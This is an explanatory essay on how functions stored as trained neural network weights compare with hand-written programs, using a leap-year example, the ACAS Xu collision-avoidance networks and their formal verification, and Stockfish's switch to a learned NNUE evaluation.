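# Learned Functions and Hand-Written Programs: What Compression into Weights Gains and Loses

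## Two ways to write down a function

A function is a fixed rule that assigns one output to every input. A calendar program contains a function that takes a year and returns whether February has 29 days; a photo app contains one that takes an image and returns a label such as "cat". For most of the history of computing, people wrote functions by hand as programs, choosing the steps and naming the parts. The main alternative today is to train an artificial neural network, which is a large arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights on examples until the formula gives good outputs. The finished weights then hold a function that nobody wrote by hand.

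Trained networks translate and recognise speech better than any program people have written line by line, but a file of their weights contains only numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from those numbers and from a network's internal activity, which steps the network carries out. Researchers disagree about how far it can succeed, and about whether neural networks are opaque by nature or only because what they have learned is complicated. Both questions are easier to follow with a function small enough to check by hand.

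### The leap year, stored three ways

In the Gregorian calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must be divisible by 400. So 2000 and 2024 were leap years, but 1900 was not.

The simplest way to store this function is as a table, with a 1 for each leap year and a 0 for every other year. A table covering years 1 to 10,000 takes 10,000 bits. Looking up an answer requires no calculation, and anyone can correct a single entry, but the table has no entries for years after 10,000.

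A programmer would write one line instead, here in the language Python:

`y%4==0 and (y%100!=0 or y%400==0)`

The sign % gives the remainder after division, == means "equals" and != means "does not equal". The line has 33 characters, or 264 bits at 8 bits each, and it is correct for every year under this calendar.

Now suppose, for illustration, that a network with 100 weights computed the same function. Computers commonly store a weight in 16 bits, so the network would take 1,600 bits, which is much less than the table but much more than the program.

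A function's description length in a given form is the number of bits it takes to write the function down in that form. The 264 bits do not include the Python interpreter, and the 1,600 do not include the code that multiplies the weights. The table could also be shorter, because the calendar repeats every 400 years. Once somebody noticed the repetition, 400 bits plus an instruction to start again would be enough. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) defines Kolmogorov complexity, a concept from information theory, as the length of the shortest description in a given computational model. No algorithm can compute it in general, so somebody who has a 1,600-bit network has no general method for finding out whether a 264-bit program would do the same job.

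Some functions may have no short program. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) compares two board games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules, applied in order of importance, are enough for unbeatable play. For Go, nobody knows a compact way to write down how good a position is. Any small set of rules leaves out others that matter, and centuries of instructional books have not supplied all the missing ones. Recognising objects is similar. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. These facts don't follow from any principle, so any system that has them must store them more or less one by one.

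### How a network computes

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results (usually with a constant), and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

The leap-year function fits into a single neuron if someone prepares the inputs. Let a be 1 when 4 divides the year and 0 when it does not, and let b and c do the same for 100 and 400. Then

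`leap = ReLU(1·a − 1·b + 1·c)`

gives 1 for 2024 (1 − 0 + 0), 0 for 1900 (1 − 1 + 0) and 1 for 2000 (1 − 1 + 1). These weights are perfectly readable, and the reason is that a person chose what a, b and c stand for. A network that received only the digits of the year would need earlier neurons to extract something like divisibility, and nothing in ordinary training obliges any of those neurons to stand for "divisible by 100".

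The weights 1, −1 and 1 can also be learned from examples. If all three weights start at 0.5, the year 1900, whose inputs are 1, 1 and 0, gives an output of 1. The correct answer is 0, and the error is the square of the difference. Calculus gives the slope of the error for each weight, which is how fast the error would grow if that weight increased. The slopes are 2 for the first weight, 2 for the second, and 0 for the third, because its input was 0. Training then subtracts a tenth of its slope from each weight. The weights become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, and the output for 1900 drops from 1 to 0.6. Repeating the step for 2024 raises the first weight to 0.44. After many rounds over 1900, 2000 and 2024, the weights settle close to 1, −1 and 1.

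This procedure is called gradient descent. Real networks arrange their neurons in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as the inputs of the next, and a method called backpropagation works out the slopes from the last layer to the first. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0* describes this process as a search through possible programs. Engineers fix the goal, the examples and a rough skeleton of the program, and the optimisation fills in the rest without the engineers choosing the steps. The examples don't determine a single set of weights either, since 1, −2 and 2 would give the same leap years.

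Large language models use an architecture called the transformer. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In a typical layer, attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes how relevant the other available tokens are and brings over a weighted mixture of their contents. A block of ordinary neurons then processes each position separately, usually with a smoother relative of ReLU in current models. The heads and the neurons both add their results to the token's running list of numbers, called the residual stream, so later layers receive what all the earlier ones contributed. The model uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher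 Chris Olah describes one kind of head, the "induction head", which finds where the current situation occurred before in the text and copies the token that came next.

The parts are simple and numerous. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open language models, describes a fairly small one, the "7B", which has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each and 9 billion weights in total. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights.

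### How much training compresses

At 16 bits per weight, the 7B model takes up 18 gigabytes. The training data that the *K2-Horizon* team released takes up 21.6 terabytes, about 1,200 times as much. Training such a model resembles file compression, and Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression* why prediction and compression are equivalent. Text that a good predictor rates as likely can be given a short code, and the total length of the code is almost exactly the error that language-model training minimises.

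The 7-billion-weight version of the language model Llama 2 compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the standard tool gzip. But the model's weights take up fourteen gigabytes, far more than it saves on one gigabyte of text, and including them in the compressed size raises the figure to 1,408.9%.

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, found that deep networks compress their training data even when the parameters are accounted for, provided that the encoding is incremental. The sender and receiver both train the same network as the data arrive, so the description includes the training script instead of the weights. The script is short; Lillicrap and Kording put the code that defines and trains an object-recognition network at under 100 lines. They point out that students can understand this code, but nobody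 can explain how the millions of weights it produces distinguish a cat from a dog.

A weight also holds less information than the sixteen bits used to store it. Morris and colleagues trained transformers on random bit strings, which have no patterns to learn, so the models could only memorise them. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

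In principle, a function in weights need not be much longer than the same function in code. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) proves, for a simple programming language, that one can convert a program into a network of bounded description length. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound grows with the cube of the program's length and the square of its number of variables, so a short program yields a network with a fairly short description. The evidence on whether training finds such a network is less encouraging.

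*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) studies small artificial languages, such as the one whose strings consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. An exact network for that language takes 139 bits if each weight is written as a fraction, where 1/10 takes fewer bits than 1117/50,000. The researchers started an evolutionary search from this network. Under the usual training objectives, the search ended with networks of 430 to 600 bits that fitted the training sample better but the language worse. Under an objective that minimized the bits needed for the network plus the bits of error, the search kept the 139-bit network. Gradient descent from perfect weights also moved away from them, though the researchers could not test their own objective there because a count of bits is not differentiable. These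 are toy languages and very small networks, but they show that weights can hold a short exact rule, even though ordinary training gives little reason to expect one.

### What a programmer can do with code

A programmer can trace a case through the Python line and see which test decided it. For 1900, the first test succeeds, the tests for 100 and 400 fail, and the answer is no. The programmer can also name a part, such as `not_a_century` for the middle test, or edit one rule. Deleting everything after the first test gives the older Julian calendar, in which every fourth year is a leap year. The programmer can predict that the answers will change only for 1700, 1800, 1900 and the other century years not divisible by 400. A colleague can then review the edit, since tools such as git show exactly which characters differ.

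Weights permit all of this in a literal sense. Anyone with the file can print every intermediate number for the year 1900 or overwrite the fifty-seventh weight, but they would not know what the numbers mean. In the 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah likens weights to a compiled program, the machine-level form that a processor runs, and the activity of the neurons to the computer's memory. A statement like y = x + 5 is useless to a reader who does not know what x and y are. People who take apart compiled software often overcome this difficulty by dividing the memory into variables and working out what each one holds, and Olah hopes researchers can do the same for networks. But unlike compiled software, a trained network never had source code. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because the network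 stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons, a hypothesis called superposition.

Success would be very useful, because nobody can check a function over images or text input by input. A few lines of code can describe behaviour over an enormous range of inputs, and a person can reason about those lines. (Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system always meets a stated requirement, also avoids checking each input, and it doesn't need a human reader.) Without something like code, engineers repair a network indirectly. According to *Software 2.0*, when a network fails on a rare case, they add more examples of that case and train it again. Retraining can change any of the weights, so a reviewer learns almost nothing by comparing the old file with the new one. *Software 2.0* knowingly accepts this tradeoff and predicts that many fields will have to choose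 between a 90% accurate model that people understand and a 99% accurate one that they don't.

### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Whether code is readable and weights are not depends on what "readable" means. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the term, and he distinguished several meanings of it.

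The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the whole model and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The leap-year line easily meets this standard. Decomposability requires each input, weight and calculation to make sense by itself. For example, a step in a medical decision procedure might read "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. For a linear model, which simply adds up weighted inputs, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but in 2016 Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep networks. After-the-fact explanation gives useful information about a result without describing the mechanism that produced it. Examples include a sentence of justification, a map of the pixels that most affected the output, and a set of similar past cases.

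Lipton argues that linear models and decision trees (branching sequences of questions) are not automatically readable, despite their reputation. A linear model with enough inputs is too large for anyone to simulate, and a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. A single case may pass through only a few of the questions in a vast tree, so a person can follow one decision and still have little idea of the whole function. Decomposability is also fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Linear models also often need heavily processed inputs to match a network's accuracy, and their weights then apply to quantities that nobody can picture.

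Large hand-written programs also fail the strict test, because no one can hold something like an operating system in mind and step through it. Programmers can still work with these programs because the pieces have names and make sense separately. This property is called decomposability, and Olah wants to recover it from networks.

After-the-fact explanations are the easiest of the four to obtain and to get wrong. As a warning, Lipton cites admissions decisions that officials attributed to "leadership" or "originality" but that often disguised racial or gender discrimination. An explanation of a network's output can likewise be plausible and fit the output while misdescribing the computation that produced it.

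## Aircraft collision avoidance: a decision table compressed into networks

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, flew on NASA's Ikhana drone in 2014. Its developers first stored its decisions in a very large table and later trained neural networks to imitate the table, so the same function exists in both forms. Its inputs and outputs are named quantities, such as a distance in feet. This has made the networks a standard test for formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a stated requirement.

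### How people computed the table

Once a second, the system gives one of five advisories about a nearby aircraft, the "intruder". "Clear of conflict" requires no turn, and the other four call for a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right. The choice depends on seven quantities: the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

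Nobody wrote the advisories one by one. People wrote a model of an encounter, in a form known as a Markov decision process. It lists the possible states, the probability of each next state given the present state and the advisory, and rewards that penalise collisions and unnecessary alerts. A method called dynamic programming then computes a score for every advisory in every state:

`Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ T(s′|s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)`

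Here R is the immediate reward for advisory a in state s, and T is the probability that s′ comes next. The sum runs over all next states, and taking the maximum assumes that the system picks the best advisory from then on. The encounter model is the readable form of this function. The table holds only the resulting scores, though an engineer can still look up all five for any state.

The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) started from a version that engineers had thinned out by a factor of 180. It had 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, and needed over 2 gigabytes. A modern computer can easily hold that much, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the developers wanted to use existing machines. In *Deep Neural Network Compression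 for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) put the practical target at under 120 megabytes.

### From 600 million numbers to 600,000

The first network had seven inputs, six hidden layers and five outputs, one for each advisory. Its 600,000 weights took up 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size. The encounter model and its solver are probably an even shorter description of the table, but a small computer cannot rerun the dynamic programming in flight in the one second available.

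Training on the ordinary squared error gave accurate scores but poor advice, because the best two advisories often have nearly equal scores and a tiny error can swap them. Julian and colleagues therefore increased the penalty for errors that lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's. The network then reproduced 90–94% of the table's turn advisories, up from 72–74%. Its best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07% of all states.

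Other methods did worse at this size. A scheme that folded the table along its symmetries changed the best advisory in only 0.34% of states, but needed 813 megabytes. Its smallest version took up 173 megabytes and changed 11.6%. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes changed more than 6%, and trees that large are too big for a person to read.

In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had a lower probability of a near mid-air collision than the table it had learned from (1.27 versus 1.55 in 10,000) and issued slightly fewer alerts. This is probably because the table has scores only at grid points and the system uses the nearest one for everything in between, whereas the network's scores vary smoothly. The simulations concentrated on near misses, so the improvement may not carry over to ordinary traffic.

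The network was also much slower than a table lookup, by a factor of about 50 in the later study. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen solved this by training 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to lost vertical separation. Each had six hidden layers of 45 neurons and about 11,000 weights. Only one network runs for a given state, which made the system 3% faster than the table. But the first set was less safe than the table, and the repairs show what the engineers had given up.

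A rule that people had added to the scores caused one problem. If an alert is in progress and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other on their present courses, the rule lowers the score for "clear of conflict". This makes the scores change abruptly where the rule takes effect. The networks reproduced that jump badly and also made errors well away from it. The engineers removed the rule from the training data and used a short calculation in ordinary code to apply it to the networks' output instead.

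The networks were also harder to tune. Designers make fixed adjustments to certain table scores while the system runs, for example to keep it from ending a strong turn too early. The same adjustments had much less effect on the networks, because the lopsided training penalty had widened the gap between the scores of the best advisory and the next. The engineers had to retrain the networks with the adjustments included. After both repairs, the networks' collision rate over 10 million simulated encounters was 1.45 in 10,000, against 1.47 for an updated table, although the networks reversed the direction of a turn somewhat more often.

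Editing the weights directly would have been impractical. When the team deleted small weights from the single large network to speed it up, the network's advice changed at scattered points across the whole range of inputs.

### Turning a requirement into constraints

Even millions of simulations leave untested cases between the simulated ones. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) aimed to cover those cases for 45 prototype networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. In these networks, the lowest score marks the best advisory.

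One requirement was that the system must never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The researchers defined this situation as a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a direction within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, a nearly opposite heading, and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. They then searched this region for a violation, meaning an input for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest of the five scores. These conditions and the weighted sums inside the network are all linear equations or inequalities. If no set of numbers satisfies all the constraints, the network meets the requirement for every input in the region.

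The simplex method, a standard algorithm, solves linear constraints efficiently. A ReLU is not linear, but it has two linear cases. The neuron is either active and passes its input on unchanged, or inactive and outputs zero. Once a verifier fixes the case for every neuron, only linear constraints remain. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz and colleagues proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

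A network with two hidden neurons, adapted from an example in their paper, is small enough to check by hand:

`h1 = ReLU(x)`

`h2 = ReLU(−x)`

`y = h1 + h2`

Suppose the requirement is that y stays below 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1. A violation needs y to be at least 1.5, and there are four cases to check:

- If both neurons are active, x and −x are both at least 0, so x is 0 and y is 0.
- If only h1 is active, y equals x, which is at most 1.
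- If only h2 is active, y equals −x, which is also at most 1.
- If neither is active, x is again 0 and so is y.

No case reaches 1.5, so the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

The Reluplex algorithm is designed to avoid going through the cases. It temporarily allows a neuron's output to be wrong for its input, and fixes these mismatches one at a time. For example, to check whether y can be at least 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1, the algorithm starts with every value at 0 and raises y to 0.5. To keep the sum correct, it then sets h1 to 0.5. This violates the first ReLU, whose input is still 0, so the algorithm raises that input to 0.5, which makes x 0.5 as well. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5, for which its output of 0 is correct. All the constraints now hold, so the algorithm has found a solution at x = 0.5 without splitting the problem into cases.

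On the real networks, the researchers let the algorithm split a neuron into its two cases only after it had repaired that neuron five times. Each split narrows the possible values of other neurons, and after the algorithm had split about a tenth of the neurons, the rest often had only one possible case left.

### What the checks found

The table gives the ten requirements in words. The times add up all the networks that gave an answer.

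| Requirement | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 109.6 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23.0 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
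| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11.1 |
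| 9. Intruder nearby after a weak right turn: strong left turn | 1 | Proved | 27.7 |
| 10. Intruder far away after a strong left turn: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

For requirement 8, the algorithm found an input on which the network disagreed with the table. The developers had already seen signs of this error in simulations and planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of requirement 2 were instead due to a mistake in the requirement. They turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

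A proof of this kind doesn't require understanding what the neurons do, unlike the compact proofs of accuracy that researchers have since built for small arithmetic networks. It does require inputs and outputs that people can interpret. People could write "straight ahead and approaching" as five ranges of numbers because each input has a physical meaning, but nobody knows how to write "contains a cat" as ranges of pixel values.

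### Collisions that no requirement covered

Each of the ten requirements concerns a single advisory. Requirement 3 guarantees a turn when an intruder approaches head-on, but it doesn't guarantee that the turn and the advisories in the following seconds will prevent a collision.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the whole sequence. They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They divided all possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups and worked backwards from each, one second at a time, keeping only earlier states from which the networks would have given the required advisory. To make this manageable, they rounded positions, speeds and angles before passing them to the networks. If a chain of states reached back to a distance at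 which the system was not yet active, they replayed the encounter without rounding.

The search usually took less than a minute to find collisions that also happened with the original networks. In one, the drone was already leaving the intruder's path when the system turned it back. Random simulation would probably have missed many such cases. Batches of 1.5 million random encounters averaged only 0.07 collisions per batch for aircraft whose vertical separation was shrinking.

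Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system was safe for a drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and the proof took about 32 minutes. It applies to an aircraft only if the aircraft's software also rounds the inputs. Bak and Tran suggest that this approach could be attractive for certification, and note that a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table. So the easiest way to verify the compressed function may be to treat it as a table again, though one that takes up far less memory than the original.

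The analysis covered only the networks, so the collisions can't all be attributed to compression. One happened because a slow drone began to turn too late, and the suggested fix was to activate the system at a greater distance. The table has the same distance limit, and networks trained on a table inherit its design errors. If real intruders manoeuvre in ways to which the encounter model assigns a very low probability, a proof about the networks will not reveal the problem.

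Arithmetic is another weak point, because mathematical proofs use exact real numbers while computers round. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it exceeded one millionth, but they acknowledged that this increases confidence in the answer without guaranteeing that it is correct.

### Larger networks

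Newer verifiers rely less on the simplex method. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes α,β-CROWN, a leading tool that calculates lower and upper bounds for each neuron and splits cases only when the bounds are too loose. The small network above shows why splits are still necessary. For x between −1 and 1, h1 and h2 can each be anything from 0 to 1, so simple bounds allow y to be as high as 2, which is too loose to prove that y stays below 1.5. If the verifier looks at positive and negative x separately, one neuron is 0 in each half and the bound drops to 1. Graphics processors can calculate such bounds for thousands of cases at once.

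Verification tools have improved considerably since 2017. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round of an annual competition, in which the tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu checks. Some of these checks had originally taken days. The largest network in the competition had 138 million weights, about ten thousand times as many as one ACAS Xu network.

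Network size alone is misleading, though. For the largest network, the tools checked whether changing some of the pixels in a single image could alter its label. Where a requirement had to hold over the entire range of inputs, as in a set of control tasks, the networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 weights. The organisers of a transformer benchmark cut their image models to two or three layers to make them small enough to verify. A benchmark on sentences used a language model to turn each sentence into numbers, but the tools verified only the classifier that received those numbers, which had about 4,000 weights. *E-Globe* (2026) still describes methods that guarantee a definite answer as scaling poorly to large networks.

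The verifiers can be wrong too. When Kaulen and colleagues judged counterexamples with a tolerance of one millionth, five of the seven tools had at least one result that counted as incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Some counterexamples violated a requirement on one machine but not on another, because the hardware rounded differently. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

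### What regulators ask for

According to *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables*, a network of this kind cannot be certified for aircraft unless someone exhaustively verifies that it is safe. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a broader set of rules, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, linked to the EU's AI Act. As Unmanned Airspace reported, they cover systems that assist people or work with them as a team. They apply to supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA left reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit the framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation.

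EASA also wants "learning assurance", meaning evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the training process. It commissioned a two-year research project from Airbus Protect and two partners on how manufacturers could supply this evidence. Formal proofs are one candidate, and the aerospace company Collins studied them with EASA. Collins also contributed three networks to the verification competition, the largest with 262,000 weights. These networks estimate how long an aircraft component will last, and their requirements include keeping the estimate within a correct range for given sensor readings.

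## Chess: a hand-written evaluation replaced by a learned one

Unlike the ACAS Xu networks, which were trained to imitate a table, the network in the chess program Stockfish replaced a hand-written evaluation function and evaluates positions much better. Stockfish is open source, and volunteers donate computer time to test proposed changes over thousands of games, so the gain in playing strength is known precisely.

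### Search and evaluation

Stockfish has two main parts: a search that tries moves and replies, and an evaluation that scores each position where the search stops. Positive scores favour White. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black can choose between replies that lead to scores of 0.5 and −0.3, and after the second, between 0.1 and 0.2. Black will pick the lower score each time, so the first move is worth −0.3 and the second is worth 0.1. White should therefore play the second.

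People still write the search as ordinary code. A complete search would reach a depth of only about eight to ten half-moves, according to the Stockfish project's FAQ, so hand-written rules discard unpromising moves and search important ones more deeply. At a depth of 50, Stockfish 15.1 considered an average of about 1.5 moves per turn, out of the 20 to 40 that are usually legal.

Until 2020 the evaluation was also hand-written, as a sum of chess ideas with names. One line of a readable version, reproduced by the University of Vermont, is

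`v += mobility_mg(pos) - mobility_mg(colorflip(pos));`

Mobility measures how freely the pieces can move, "mg" stands for middle game, and `colorflip` swaps the two sides. The line therefore adds White's mobility minus Black's to the score v.

A developer's note from June 2021, copied in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021), shows the whole sum for one position. Each side has a queen, two rooks, two bishops and a knight, but Black has six pawns to White's five. The middle-game scores were:

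| Term | What it covers | White | Black | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Value of the pieces | – | – | −0.73 |
| Imbalance | Combinations of pieces | – | – | −0.21 |
| Pawns | Pawn structure | 0.35 | 0.19 | +0.16 |
| Knights | Placement | 0.04 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Bishops | Placement | −0.34 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Rooks | Placement | 0.12 | 0.08 | +0.04 |
| Queens | Placement | 0.00 | −0.27 | +0.27 |
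| Mobility | Freedom to move | 0.84 | 0.01 | +0.83 |
| King safety | Exposure to attack | −0.99 | −0.72 | −0.27 |
| Threats | Attacks on enemy pieces | 0.27 | 0.73 | −0.46 |
| Passed pawns | Pawns that no enemy pawn can stop | 0.00 | 0.79 | −0.79 |
| Space | Room behind the pawns | 0.61 | 0.24 | +0.37 |
| Winnable | Chances of converting an advantage | – | – | 0.00 |
| Total | | | | −1.03 |

A second column of endgame scores totalled −2.14. The program combined the two totals according to how much material was left, made small adjustments, and arrived at −1.00, roughly a pawn in Black's favour. A chess player can see the reasons in the table. White's pieces are much more active, but Black has an extra pawn, two passed pawns and more threats.

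The network's score for the same position was +1.54, which favours White.

### A network that updates instead of recalculating

The network is called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". Programmers of shogi (Japanese chess) developed it first. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021), a post on a mathematics blog, explains the original Stockfish version.

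The network's inputs are all 0 or 1. Each one stands for a combination of the king's square, another piece's square, and the kind of piece it is, such as "my king is on g1, and there is an enemy knight on f4". With 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece, and 10 kinds of piece (five types, mine or theirs), there are 40,960 combinations. Another 64 unused inputs, left over from shogi, bring the total to 41,024. The network has one such set for each king.

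The first layer turns each set into 256 sums. The resulting 512 numbers pass through two layers of 32 neurons each, and a final neuron produces the score. The first layer contains all but 17,500 of the roughly 10.5 million weights.

Calculating that layer in full for every position would be far too slow, so the program updates the sums after each move. It can do this because most inputs are 0 and add nothing, which makes each of the 256 sums a constant plus one weight for every piece on the board other than the kings. When a knight moves from g1 to f3, only two inputs change. If one of the sums is 40, and its weights for the knight are 7 on g1 and 12 on f3, the new sum is 40 − 7 + 12 = 45. A capture changes three inputs. The program recalculates the sums from scratch only for a king that has moved, because every input in that king's set depends on the king's square.

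Even so, the network cut Stockfish's speed from about 100 million positions per second to 50 million. Leela Chess Zero, a rival program with a much deeper network, reached 40,000.

The old Stockfish generated the first training data by searching millions of positions with its hand-written evaluation, and the network learned to predict the resulting scores. The network probably surpassed that evaluation because a search score reflects what happens several moves later, and the network learned to estimate this score from the position alone.

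### The gain, and the removal of the old code

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

`1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))`

Stockfish's August 2020 announcement, *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, reports 60,000 fast games between the hand-written evaluation and the learned network. The network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, for a score of 63%, or a lead of 92.8 Elo with a margin of error of 2.1. In 40,000 games with more time and eight processor threads, its lead was 89.5 Elo.

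The old evaluation stayed in the program for another three years. The archived wiki page *Stockfish NNUE* describes a patch that limited the network to positions where material was fairly balanced. In lopsided positions the program used the old code, which was accurate enough and faster.

Stockfish's developers deleted the hand-written evaluation in July 2023. In their explanation, copied in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, they called it probably the best evaluation of its class, but it made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code and hardly affected the engine's strength any more. They had also hoped it would suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but it had not. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered the engine's rating by 1.7 to 2.4 Elo, equivalent to scoring about 49.7% instead of 50%. Version 16.1, the first release without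 it, had a second, smaller network for easily decided positions.

Stockfish is still the strongest program in the main engine tournament. In early 2026 it beat the newcomer Reckless by 59 to 41 in the final of the 29th Top Chess Engine Championship. This was its twelfth title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Stockfish 19, dated September 2026 in Next Chess Move's build log, is up to 44 Elo stronger than version 18, which was up to 46 Elo stronger than version 17. The gap to human players is now too large to measure, because measuring it would require a person to draw or win at least a handful of games.

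### What disappeared with the terms

To recover some of the old detail, the 2021 developer's note splits the network's score into a material part and a "positional" part. From Black's side, these came to +0.57 and −2.12. The positional part now covers mobility, king safety, threats and most of the other rows in the table in a single number, with no breakdown.

The note also estimates what each piece is worth by taking it off the board and running the network again. White's queen was worth 12.4 and Black's only 5.0. The old evaluation had given Black credit for its passed pawns, but the one on h4 had a negative value for Black in this test, probably because it stands between Black's own rook and the white king. These estimates are useful for understanding the position, but they aren't a breakdown of the score. Because each piece's value depends on the others, they add up to about +16 for White,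 ten times the score itself.

In Stockfish, a score of 1.0 used to mean an advantage of one pawn. The network's scores were much less tied to material, so the developers redefined 1.0 as a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. The new score is arguably more useful, but a player can't tell from it why one side is ahead.

The old terms could also be adjusted one at a time. Doubling the mobility term in the example would have moved the middle-game total from −1.03 to −0.20, and anyone could have calculated this beforehand. The network has no weight for mobility. In the TalkChess thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), one user praised evaluations that people could tune and complained that the network offered strength without style. Another replied that the old evaluation was a lot of code to maintain and that removing it was a judgement call for the maintainers.

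The developers lost less than the users did. With the old code, they could see exactly how an edit would change a score, but they still had to play games to find out whether the program would win more often. The same tests work for a network. They require many games because strong programs usually draw. With 600 games instead of 60,000, the margin of error in the first NNUE test would have been about 21 Elo instead of 2.1, too wide to detect most improvements. According to Wikipedia's *Stockfish (chess)*, the project's testing framework had played over 10 billion games and used more than 20,200 years of processor time by June 2026.

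### Looking for human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, built by the AI company DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result, and a search then uses both. It trained on no human games, so it would have learned any human chess concepts independently.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for such concepts using the hand-written terms of Stockfish 8, including mobility, king safety and threats. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops, and calculated the value of every concept for positions from 100,000 games played by humans.

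For each concept they trained a probe, which is a simple formula that tries to predict the concept from the network's internal activity:

`predicted mobility = w1·z1 + w2·z2 + … + b`

The z's are the 16,384 activity values after one of the network's 20 layers. Training the probe sets the w's and the constant b, with a penalty that keeps most of the w's at zero. If the probe makes good predictions on new positions, that layer holds the concept in a form that is easy to read out. The researchers repeated this for every layer and for many stages of AlphaZero's training. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board and probes to predict random numbers.

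The probes predicted many concepts better from the network's activity than from the board. The board already contains all the information needed to work out a concept like mobility, but a network can make that information easier to extract. Early in training, material was the main predictor of AlphaZero's estimate of the result, and king safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run developed in much the same way.

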